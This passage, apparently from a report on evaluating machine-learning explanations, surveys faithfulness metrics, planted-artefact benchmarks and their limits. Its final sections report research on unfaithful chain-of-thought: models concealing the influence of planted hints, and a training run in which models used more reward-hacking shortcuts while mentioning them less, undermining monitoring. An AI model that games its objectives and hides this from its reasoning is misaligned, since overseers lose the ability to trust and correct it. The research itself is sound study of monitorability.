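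Jianlong Zhou and colleagues found that the computed measures cover the five properties unevenly. Their summary has ten entries for feature attributions, five for explanations that use a simpler model, and two for explanations that use examples. The measures for attributions mostly test soundness, and the others mostly test simplicity. They call for more work on clarity, broadness and completeness. The gap in completeness matters most to auditors, because a lender can hide a rule by lying about it or by leaving it out of the explanation.

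### Removing the features with the highest scores

The most direct test of a feature attribution is to remove the features it ranks highest and see how far the model's output moves. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, describe a standard version, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ_k [f(x) − f(x_k)], for k from 1 to L

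Here f(x) is the model's output for the original input, x_k is the input without its k highest-ranked features, and L is the number of removals. Researchers average the result over many inputs, and a higher value indicates a better explanation.

In the lender's scorecard, removing a feature can mean replacing it with the average applicant's value. Since the lender refused the loan, the relevant change is the rise in the applicant's score from 20. SHAP ranked income first, then the district, debt and years in the job. Removing them in that order raises the score by 20, 35, 41 and finally 43 points, so the AOPC is 139 / 5 = 27.8. The false attribution from the first section moved the district's 15 points to income and put the district last. With that order, the rises are 20, 26, 28 and 43 points, and the AOPC is only 23.4, so comparing the two values reveals an error that checking the sum did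 not.

In a variant, researchers remove the lowest-ranked features first, and a good explanation should then give a low AOPC. Researchers can also remove each feature separately, restoring it before removing the next, and calculate the correlation between the features' scores and the resulting changes in the model's output. For the lender, ignoring signs, this correlation is 1 for the true attribution and about 0.69 for the false one.

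These measures can fail when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a model gives an applicant 1 point for having a guarantor or owning a home, with no extra credit for both, and 0.1 points for having a landline. An applicant with all three scores 1.1. Compared with someone who has none of them, the Shapley values are 0.5 for the guarantor, 0.5 for the home and 0.1 for the landline. Removing either the guarantor or the home alone doesn't change the score, because the other still earns the point, but removing the landline lowers it by 0.1. The correlation between the Shapley values, which are the correct scores, and these changes (0, 0, 0.1) is −1, the worst possible value. An attribution that gave all the credit to the landline would get a perfect 1.

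AOPC handles this case better if enough features are removed. When features are removed in the correct order, the output has fallen by 0, 1 and 1.1 after one, two and three removals. This gives an AOPC of 0.525, against 0.325 for a ranking that puts the landline first. But if the researcher stops after one removal, the ranking that puts the landline first scores higher, with 0.05 against 0. With pixels or words, many features may carry the same information, and nobody knows in advance how many removals are enough.

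### Retraining after the removal

A more basic problem is that replacing the district with its average value, as in the scorecard example, creates an applicant who lives one quarter in a listed district, which is impossible. The scorecard still gives a sensible answer, but a neural network may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy is lost when pixels are removed, with and without retraining. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network had failed largely because the altered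 photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

They therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share t of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Calculate the drop in accuracy: drop(t) = accuracy with intact images − accuracy after retraining without the top t.

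A larger drop in accuracy means the map is better at identifying the pixels that matter. Removing 90% of the pixels at random lowers accuracy from 76.68% to 63.53%, or 13.15 percentage points, so a useful explainer has to cause a larger drop than this.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal on three image collections, at every share of pixels tested. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better than random, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did not. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so a map can depend on what a network has learned and still be a poor guide to which pixels carry the information.

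Retraining creates a different problem, because researchers end up testing a different network from the one they set out to explain. Suppose a lender's model relies only on income, and the data also record tax paid, which rises and falls exactly with income. A correct attribution ranks income first and tax last. After researchers remove income and retrain, the new model uses tax instead and is just as accurate. Accuracy falls only when they remove tax, so the correct attribution appears to have ranked the features in the wrong order. An explainer that wrongly split the credit between income and tax would score better, because researchers would remove both early.

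Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can delay the drop, and recommend measuring it at several levels of removal. A sudden fall can then show that the features were redundant, but not which of them the original model used. They also advise researchers whose models explicitly select features to delete the ignored ones before retraining. That would solve the problem with tax, but people often use an explainer on a neural network to find out which features it ignores. Jianlong Zhou and colleagues conclude that ROAR to some degree measures what is in the data rather than how the original model decides.

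Later work found that ROAR also favours blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) proposed a new method that did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR. Smoothing the method's maps closed the gap, although smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a similar persistent bias in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. A sharp map marks scattered pixels for removal, so the new network can still use their neighbours, while a blurry map marks whole patches.

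### Stability under small changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They measure the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a small distance of x

Here e(x) is the explanation, written as a list of scores, and the double bars stand for length or distance. A low value means the explanation is stable.

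One study tested seven explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, and found most of them unstable. In one case, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The network gave the same answer with almost the same probability (0.7307 instead of 0.7308), but the saliency map was very different. LIME and SHAP were stable on a simple linear classifier but varied widely on a small neural network. Methods that work by altering the input were less stable overall than those that use gradients.

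An unstable explanation can still be correct. Suppose again that the lender stops counting income above £60,000. An extra pound of income raises the score at a rate of 2 points per £1,000 for an applicant earning £59,900, but adds nothing for one earning £60,100. A correct explanation therefore changes by 2 over a distance of 0.2 (in thousands of pounds), a ratio of 10. This jump comes from the lender's rule, so an explainer that smoothed it over would mislead an auditor. An explainer can also be perfectly stable but useless if it returns the same scores for everybody.

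Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) use proofs and experiments in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* to show that smoother models tend to have more stable explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see its erratic behaviour, while someone trying to understand the thing being modelled needs the stable part. By this reasoning, an auditor should usually want explanations that show the erratic behaviour.

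Measures called "stability" can differ. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) found papers that use one name for different quantities and different names for the same one. Max-sensitivity, for instance, is the largest change in the explanation, without dividing by the distance between inputs. In the capped-income example, it is 2 however close together the two incomes are, while the ratio of change to distance rises from 10 to 1,000 if the incomes are £59,999 and £60,001.

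### Consistency and sufficiency

A different approach is to check explanations against one another. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, start from an image classifier that says "savannah" and gives the reason "contains a zebra". If that is a good reason, other images with the same explanation should also get the answer "savannah". So should any other image that contains a zebra, even if its own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". They turn these two requirements into probabilities:

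Consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

Sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ )

Here x′ is a random input from the population on which people will use the model. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision.

In an example from the Adult data, a model predicted that a man earned at most $50,000, and an explainer returned an anchor for him. The anchor's conditions applied to 1,690 people in the test set, and the model made the same prediction for 1,655 of them, a sufficiency of about 0.98. The explainer gave exactly this anchor to only 53 people, who all had the same prediction, so the consistency was 1. With a lower precision threshold, the anchor applied to 7,438 people and its sufficiency was 0.95.

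SHAP has perfect consistency because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two people with identical scores must have identical outputs. But consistency doesn't measure whether the scores credit the right features. If the lender secretly moved every applicant's district points to income, the scores would still add up to the same total, and consistency would still be 1. Sufficiency would be a stricter test, but it requires a way to tell whether one applicant's explanation applies to another, and a list of SHAP scores doesn't provide one. *DISCRET* (2024), which uses both measures for models that estimate treatment effects, reports sufficiency only for explanations in the form of rules.

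An auditor must also see the same explanation more than once to estimate these probabilities. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with a classifier of film reviews. They estimated a consistency of 0.69 for an explainer that highlighted the most heavily weighted word, 0.54 for anchors and 0.37 for an explainer that always highlighted the first word. An explainer that highlighted every word had a true consistency of 1, but its estimate was 0 because no two reviews were the same, so no explanation appeared twice. SHAP values have the same problem, with an estimated consistency between 0 and 0.03 on six datasets. Rounding the values helped on some datasets, raising the estimate to 0.95 on Adult, but left it at 0 on a set of chess positions.

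The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate is roughly proportional to the number of different explanations. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves was used to explain itself, the true value was 1, but the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9. When every explanation is unique, more samples don't help. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two explainers can look identical on every finite sample even though one scores 1 on both consistency and sufficiency and the other scores 0.5.

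Both measures also depend on the population. When the Adult data was split into two groups with different shares of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP in the other. A lender that tested its explainer on last year's applicants would have to test it again if the mix of applicants changed.

### When explanations disagree

Many practitioners run several explainers on the same decision, and the results often conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in technology and finance for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Most ignored differences in the features' scores because the methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

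Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common:

Feature agreement = |top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if both explanations put it in the same position. In the first section's loan example, SHAP ranked income first and the district second, while LIME, limited to two features, kept the district and debt. They share one of two features, so their feature agreement is 1/2. If LIME ranks the district first, their rank agreement is 0.

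The researchers then compared six explanation methods on records, news articles and photographs. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or pixels. LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, agreed on 95% of their top patches. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001. Disagreement also tended to grow with the complexity of the model and the number of features.

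In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, researchers, data scientists and engineers compared conflicting explanations of a model that predicted reoffending risk. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. This is a danger for audits, because someone could choose the explanation that makes the model look best.

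As with SHAP and LIME on the capped income, disagreement does not show that any of the explanations is false. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated part of the comparison and found similar disagreement, but they attribute most of it to the methods' different ways of measuring an effect. One of their examples is an outcome that is the sum of several terms, one of which is simply a feature X₂ with an average value of 2. For a person whose X₂ is also 2, the methods give three different answers:

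- The gradient is 1, because the outcome rises by 1 when X₂ rises by 1.
- The gradient multiplied by the input is 2, because X₂ adds 2 to the outcome compared with a value of zero.
- Integrated gradients, with the average person as the starting point, gives 0, because this person's X₂ is no different from the average.

Disagreement between two explanations proves an error only when both are supposed to answer the same question. If two programs estimate the same Shapley values from the same background data, and one gives income a value of −20 and the other +5, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence that explanations are correct. In some networks, layer-wise relevance propagation and the gradient multiplied by the input are mathematically the same, as Koenen and Wright note, so a match between them doesn't confirm that either is correct.

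### When the measures disagree

If measures of faithfulness agreed with one another, they could show which explainer to believe. In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues tested whether they do, using four saliency methods, an edge detector as a control, and a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes.

The best-scoring method depended on the order in which pixels were removed and the colours that replaced them. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour, the gradient multiplied by the input had the best AOPC. With random colours instead, SHAP did. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector was among the best, although it does not use the network, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

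The measures were also unreliable from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues used a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The consistency score is 1 if a measure ranks the explainers in the same order for every image, and about 0 if the order is random. Researchers often regard scores below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest score in the study was 0.48. Different measures were also only weakly correlated with one another. The correlation between the one-feature-at-a-time measure and AOPC, when the highest-ranked pixels were changed first, ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method.

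Some of these conflicts have identifiable causes. Painting over the pixels along an edge with one colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so the network can still recognise the object. Some methods also give negative scores to pixels that count against the network's answer, so removing the lowest-ranked pixels removes those rather than the pixels that make no difference.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that because they tested one network on one task, their results show only that such measures may be unreliable, not that they always are. They advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own model and to use several measures. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the checks for newer measures but points out that reliability is necessary, not sufficient, for a measure to be valid. For example, a measure could rank the edge detector first on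 every image and have a perfect alpha. To find out whether a measure picks the right explanation, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, for instance because they planted it.

### How often researchers evaluate their methods

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, tallied how researchers had tested new explanation methods. They searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced such a method.

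| Evaluation | Share of the 312 papers |
|---|---|
| Only examples for readers to judge by eye | 33% |
| At least one computed measure | 58% |
| A study with users | 22% |
| A study with experts in the field of use | about 5% |

From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with computed measures rose slightly, the share that relied only on examples fell, and the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Earlier reviews had found much less testing. In one, only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. The improvement may be smaller than this comparison suggests, since Nauta and colleagues looked only at leading conferences, where standards are probably higher.

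The 58% also overstates how often researchers tested whether explanations were true. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties, including correctness (their term for faithfulness) and coherence (their term for plausibility). Most of the papers with computed measures tested only one or two. Seventy-three tested only one, often coherence.

The review lists which papers in a wider set of 361 used each test, including some papers that only apply or evaluate existing methods. About 60 compared explanations with what people expected to see, about 30 removed or added features one by one, and five randomised a model's weights. So few randomised weights partly because Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation tests only in 2018.

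These counts show that researchers were already shifting towards measurement before Leavitt and Morcos called for it in October 2020. The counts end too early to show whether that call, or the 2021 survey by Jianlong Zhou and colleagues, changed what researchers measured.

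## Whether explanations point to what the model used

Measures of faithfulness conflict, and for an ordinary model nobody knows which explanation is right. Researchers can avoid this problem with planted ground truth: they plant a feature or fault in a model or its data, so they know the right explanation in advance. Such tests are the most direct evidence on whether explanations point to what a model used. Auditors have also used explanations to find spurious features, including the source tag in the horse pictures and the word "Posting" in the newsgroup posts. But these successes show only that explanations sometimes find such features, because nobody can count the ones they missed.

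In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Yilun Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built models that had to rely on a known artefact and checked whether explanations pointed to it.

### Forcing a model to use an artefact

Their running example is a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre stamps the time on its images, so most stamped images show cancer. The network could use the stamp, but it could also ignore it and use the medical signs. Simply adding a stamp therefore does not establish what a correct explanation would show. The researchers removed this uncertainty in three steps:

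1. Reassign the labels. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. With r = 0.5, the labels are coin tosses, and nothing in the original images helps to predict them.
2. Add an artefact that depends on the new label. For example, stamp every image whose new label is "cancer" and leave the others alone.
3. Train a network and test it on new images altered in the same way. Without using the artefact, no network can expect to be right more often than the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 50% when r = 0.5. A network that does much better must be using the artefact.

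Luck cannot explain a high score. The chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 coin tosses correctly is less than 1 in 10^43.

The researchers then calculated how much of an explanation's credit went to the artefact:

Attribution share = Σ |s_i| over the artefact's region / Σ |s_i| over the whole image

Here s_i is the score of pixel i. If r is 0.5 and the network is almost always right, a correct explanation should have a share close to 100%.

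The region has to include every place where an artefact could appear. Suppose a stamp on the top edge goes with "cancer" and a stamp on the bottom edge goes with "healthy". A network could look only at the top edge and answer "healthy" whenever it is empty. A correct map of a healthy image would highlight the empty top edge, although the stamp is at the bottom. A researcher who counted only the bottom edge would mark this map as wrong, so Yilun Zhou's team counted both edges for every image.

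### Saliency maps of bird photographs

For their main experiment, the researchers downloaded photographs of bird species that a network had often confused. They trained 100 networks, each on two similar species with randomly reassigned labels. For each network, they gave one class one of five artefacts: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noise, or a watermark with "IMG" and four random digits.

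Seventy of the networks classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. The researchers explained these networks' decisions with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No method consistently had an attribution share near 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a map with random scores. On average, a pixel inside the region received about three times as much credit from SHAP as a pixel outside it. But SHAP's share depended heavily on the type of artefact, which an auditor would not know in advance.

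The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, measures what changes when it hides parts of an image. Hiding parts can remove a watermark but can hardly add one. If a medical network treated a missing stamp as a sign of health, the maps for healthy patients would be the most misleading.

In the first of three further experiments, the researchers computed maps at several points during training. A network can become more accurate only by relying more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the attribution should rise too. It rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks.

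Next, they made the artefacts easier or harder to see, for example by changing the size of the watermark's text. Again, only SHAP with watermarks showed a consistent trend, doing better with larger text. Auditors most need help finding small artefacts, which people overlook, but no method found those reliably.

The last experiment raised r above 0.5, so that the birds also carried some information. The researchers used Shapley values to work out how much credit the artefact should get. If r = 0.7 and the network is always right, its accuracy is 50% with no information, 100% with the artefact alone, and at most 70% with the rest of the image alone. Revealing the artefact raises accuracy by 50 percentage points if it comes first and by at least 30 if it comes second, an average of at least 40. Revealing the rest of the image adds at most 20 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second,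 an average of at most 10. The artefact should therefore get at least 40 of the 50 points, or 80% of the credit. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r.

With watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as expected, and plain gradients stayed close to the predicted range for images that had the watermark. With the other artefacts, no method showed the expected trend. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP because SHAP divides up a network's output on one image, while this calculation divides up the network's accuracy over many images.

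The attribution share is also a stricter test than some audits need. Suppose an artefact covers 10% of an image and a map gives each of its pixels five times the score of the others. A person would probably notice the artefact at once, yet its share would be only 50/(50 + 90), or 36%. A low share shows that the map misstates how much the artefact matters, but not whether an auditor who sees the map would find the fault.

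### Decisive words and decoys

The same procedure works for text. Yilun Zhou's team gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with a positive label and to "a" in the rest. The trained networks labeled more than 97% of new reviews correctly, so they must have used these articles.

The networks used attention, which combines the words of a review in a weighted average:

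h = Σ a_i × h_i

Here h_i is a list of numbers that represents word i, and the attention weights a_i add up to 1. People often read a large weight as a sign that the word was important. In the first network, the articles were the only words that mattered, but they got 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 networks, the articles got an average of 10.3% of the attention.

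A likely reason is that the network computes each h_i from both the word and its surrounding words. The numbers for "beer" may already record whether "a" or "the" came before it. If the network then attends to "beer", it also gets the information about the article, and the attention weights don't show which word that information came from.

The researchers also tested decoys. They split each review in two and made the articles in only one half depend on the label. In the other half, they changed every article to the same randomly chosen one. The table gives averages over 11 networks for each version.

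| Position of decisive articles | Decisive articles: share of words | Decisive articles: share of attention | Decoys: share of words | Decoys: share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 7.9% | 10.3% | none | none |
| First half | 4.1% | 15.9% | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 12.0% | 4.1% | 12.6% |

When the decisive articles were in the second half, they got slightly less attention than the decoys. Networks trained in the same way also differed greatly in their attention. One network with decisive articles in the first half attended almost exclusively to them, but no longer did so when the researchers trained it again.

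Rationale models did better. In these models, a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those, so the explanation contains everything the classifier receives. Each selector had to pick between 7% and 15% of the words. All but one picked about as many articles as they could. The exception mostly picked the first few words of each review, though it still included some articles.

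With decoys present, the selectors still picked almost only articles, but they included decoys and missed some decisive articles. This happened most with a selector trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good choices. A rationale therefore guarantees that the classifier used no words outside the selection, but not that every selected word mattered, so an auditor could waste time on the decoys.

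### Earlier benchmarks

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut out ten kinds of objects, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into photographs of ten kinds of scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

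The objects clearly mattered more to the object network. Yang and Kim could therefore test explainers without knowing exactly how much credit an object deserved. They made three comparisons:

- On the same image, an explainer should give the object more credit in the object network than in the scene network. Grad-CAM did best of the saliency methods, and guided backpropagation barely distinguished the two.
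- In the scene network, a pasted object should get less credit than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were right most often.
- A patch that does not affect a network's output should not attract extra credit. The researchers pasted in a dog and adjusted its pixels until the output was almost the same as without it. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients still gave that area much more credit in over 80% of images.

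They also varied how many kinds of scene contained dogs. When only bamboo forests contained them, removing the dogs cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every kind of scene contained dogs, removing them made little difference. The importance that Grad-CAM assigned to the dogs followed this pattern closely, while the importance assigned by other saliency methods changed much less.

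Yilun Zhou and colleagues object that a network in this kind of design may not use the planted object as researchers expect. If the scenery always matches the label, a network can ignore a dog that also matches the label. The fall to 78% in Yang and Kim's figures partly answers this objection, because it shows that the network did use the dogs. But it also shows that the network used the scenery, so the correct split of credit between the two is unknown.

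The objection is stronger against a 2020 benchmark by Adebayo and others. In their pictures of dogs and birds, the background always matched the animal, and they assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. Yilun Zhou's team trained a network on the same pictures and found that it did well with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. Cutting out the animal also leaves a dog-shaped or bird-shaped hole, which a network could still use to recognise the animal. A map that traced the outline might then be correct, but the benchmark would count it as a mistake.

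The two teams measured different things, so their results do not give a single ranking of explainers. Yang and Kim checked whether explainers gave credit to unimportant objects, and did not test SHAP. Yilun Zhou's team measured how much credit explainers gave to an important artefact, and found that SHAP did best, although the methods they tested were unreliable as a group.

### How far planted artefacts resemble natural ones

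Yang and Kim accept that a method could pass their tests and still give wrong explanations of ordinary photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Planted tests are therefore more useful for identifying bad methods than for confirming that a method is good.

Most planted tests are easy because they use one cue and researchers know where it is. A real model may rely a little on a hospital's watermark and a lot on medical signs, so an explanation has to show how much each one matters. The bird experiments with r above 0.5 came closest to this situation, and their maps generally did not follow the expected pattern. However, the main bird experiment may have been unusually hard in another way. Its labels were random, so the networks had no reason to learn anything coherent about birds, and their haphazard responses to feathers and branches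 might have made the maps noisier than a normal network's.

Some natural artefacts cover the whole image, such as the tint that distinguished the two hospitals in Delzer and Bender's tissue images. Any heatmap of these images would have an attribution share of 100%, so it would pass the test without showing whether the network used the colour or the shape of the cells.

Yilun Zhou and colleagues suggest using software that generates images and text to plant more realistic features. They also recommend a "dry run" before an audit, in which developers train extra networks that have to use a known artefact and check that their planned explainer highlights it. The result is more likely to carry over if the dry run uses the same kind of data and network as the real audit. For instance, a lender that suspected a watermark on scanned documents could test its explainer on scans with watermarks of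 several sizes.

### One attribution, opposite models

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that no test based on a single attribution from SHAP, integrated gradients or a similar method can guarantee better results than random guessing about how a model responds to small changes in its input.

In an invented example, three lenders score people on income alone. Incomes are spread evenly from zero to £100,000, and one applicant earns £25,000.

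| Lender | Rule | Applicant's score | Average score | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 point per £1,000 | 25 | 50 | −25 |
| B | Starts at 50 and loses 1 point per £1,000 up to £50,000, then gains 3 points per £1,000 | 25 | 50 | −25 |
| C | Gains 1 point per £1,000 up to £50,000, then loses 3 points per £1,000 | 25 | 0 | +25 |

Lenders A and B have the same SHAP value, but a small pay rise would help this applicant with A and hurt them with B. Lenders A and C treat everyone who earns up to £50,000 identically, yet their SHAP values have opposite signs. This is because SHAP compares the applicant with the average, which depends on how the lender scores people who earn £80,000. Those scores have no bearing on what a small pay rise would do for someone who earns £25,000.

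The proof uses the same idea. Whatever a model does near an input, one can change its behaviour further away until the attribution takes any chosen value. The theorem puts a limit on any test that relies on the attribution alone:

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the minimum chance, across all models that respond to the feature, that the test detects the response. Specificity is the minimum chance, across all models that do not respond, that the test reports no response. A test with 80% sensitivity can have at most 20% specificity, which is no better than ignoring the model and reporting a response at random 80% of the time.

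The theorem is about guarantees for every possible model, and attributions might be more reliable on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of records and three of images. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attributions could have predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on records, but no method did well on images. The image results matter less for audits because the researchers changed single pixels, while an auditor usually looks for something larger, such as a watermark.

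SHAP's relatively good result on the bird photographs does not contradict this. In that test, SHAP compared each image with the whole test set, in which about half the images had the artefact. This comparison works well for judging whether the artefact contributed to the answer, but much less well for predicting what a small change would do.

Apart from linear models, which the theorem does not cover, some options remain. A gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change in any smooth model. For larger changes, there are the repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. A response of that size cannot be an infinitely thin spike, because the output needs some distance to rise and fall. After n random queries, the chance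 of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n,

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. The auditor also has to suspect the right features first, and finding suspects was the main reason for using attributions.

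### Known answers inside language models

More recent benchmarks test explanations of a language model's internal workings. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers four tasks and five models. It tests an explanation by changing something inside the model, rather than planting an artefact, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

One part of the benchmark tests methods that find a circuit, the set of components and connections a model needs for a task. A good circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour, and the score combines results for circuits of different sizes, so a method cannot get the best score just by including everything. The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. Suppose a model adds 21 and 15, and a researcher believes that one part of its activations holds the carried digit.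 The researcher replaces that part with the corresponding part from 27 plus 15, which does carry a digit. If the researcher is right, the model should output 46 instead of 36.

The best methods for finding circuits either scored each component's contribution or learned which components they could switch off. The best method for finding stored quantities was distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns from examples where researchers have already specified the quantity. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, which fits later evidence that single neurons are easier to interpret than many researchers had thought.

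*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on this benchmark. Entrants improved circuit-finding by combining methods and filtering out components whose effect on the model was unstable. In the competition's other part, they made large gains with methods that can represent nonlinear relationships.

These are real advances, and the tests are much harder to pass by accident than a test of whether a heatmap looks right. But the strongest result for stored quantities came from a method that requires the auditor to specify what to look for. An auditor can use such a method to check a suspicion that a model uses, say, an applicant's gender, but it is less useful for finding a spurious feature that nobody has thought of.

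### Planted hints and written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way. Researchers test this by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer D. If a model answers B without the hint and D with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

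Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models describe the influence of hints on their answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to solve problems in writing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence in 59% of the cases where the hint influenced its answer, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model from the same company. The other reasoning models also did much better than the ordinary ones. An auditor who relied on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning would still have missed about two in five of these influences.

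A language model can give different answers to the same question by chance, so a switch to D does not prove that the hint caused it. The bird experiment avoided this problem. Asking each question several times, with and without the hint, would reduce it here.

The results also depend on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single percentage therefore cannot describe how faithful a model's reasoning is in general. The low rate for helpful hints is more worrying for an auditor, because a spurious feature that usually gives the right answer is a helpful hint.

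*Lie to Me* describes tests in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If inserting a serious mistake into a step does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that step.

Models' written reasoning can be unfaithful even when testers haven't planted a hint in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful. This method finds only the cases that lead to a visible contradiction.

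### Unmentioned shortcuts and unwritten reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, includes an analysis of a small training run, separate from any product, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The analysis tracked shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

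| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Terms associated with shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had improved, but its solutions showed more signs of shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

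The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a different problem when it tested advanced models before release: several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

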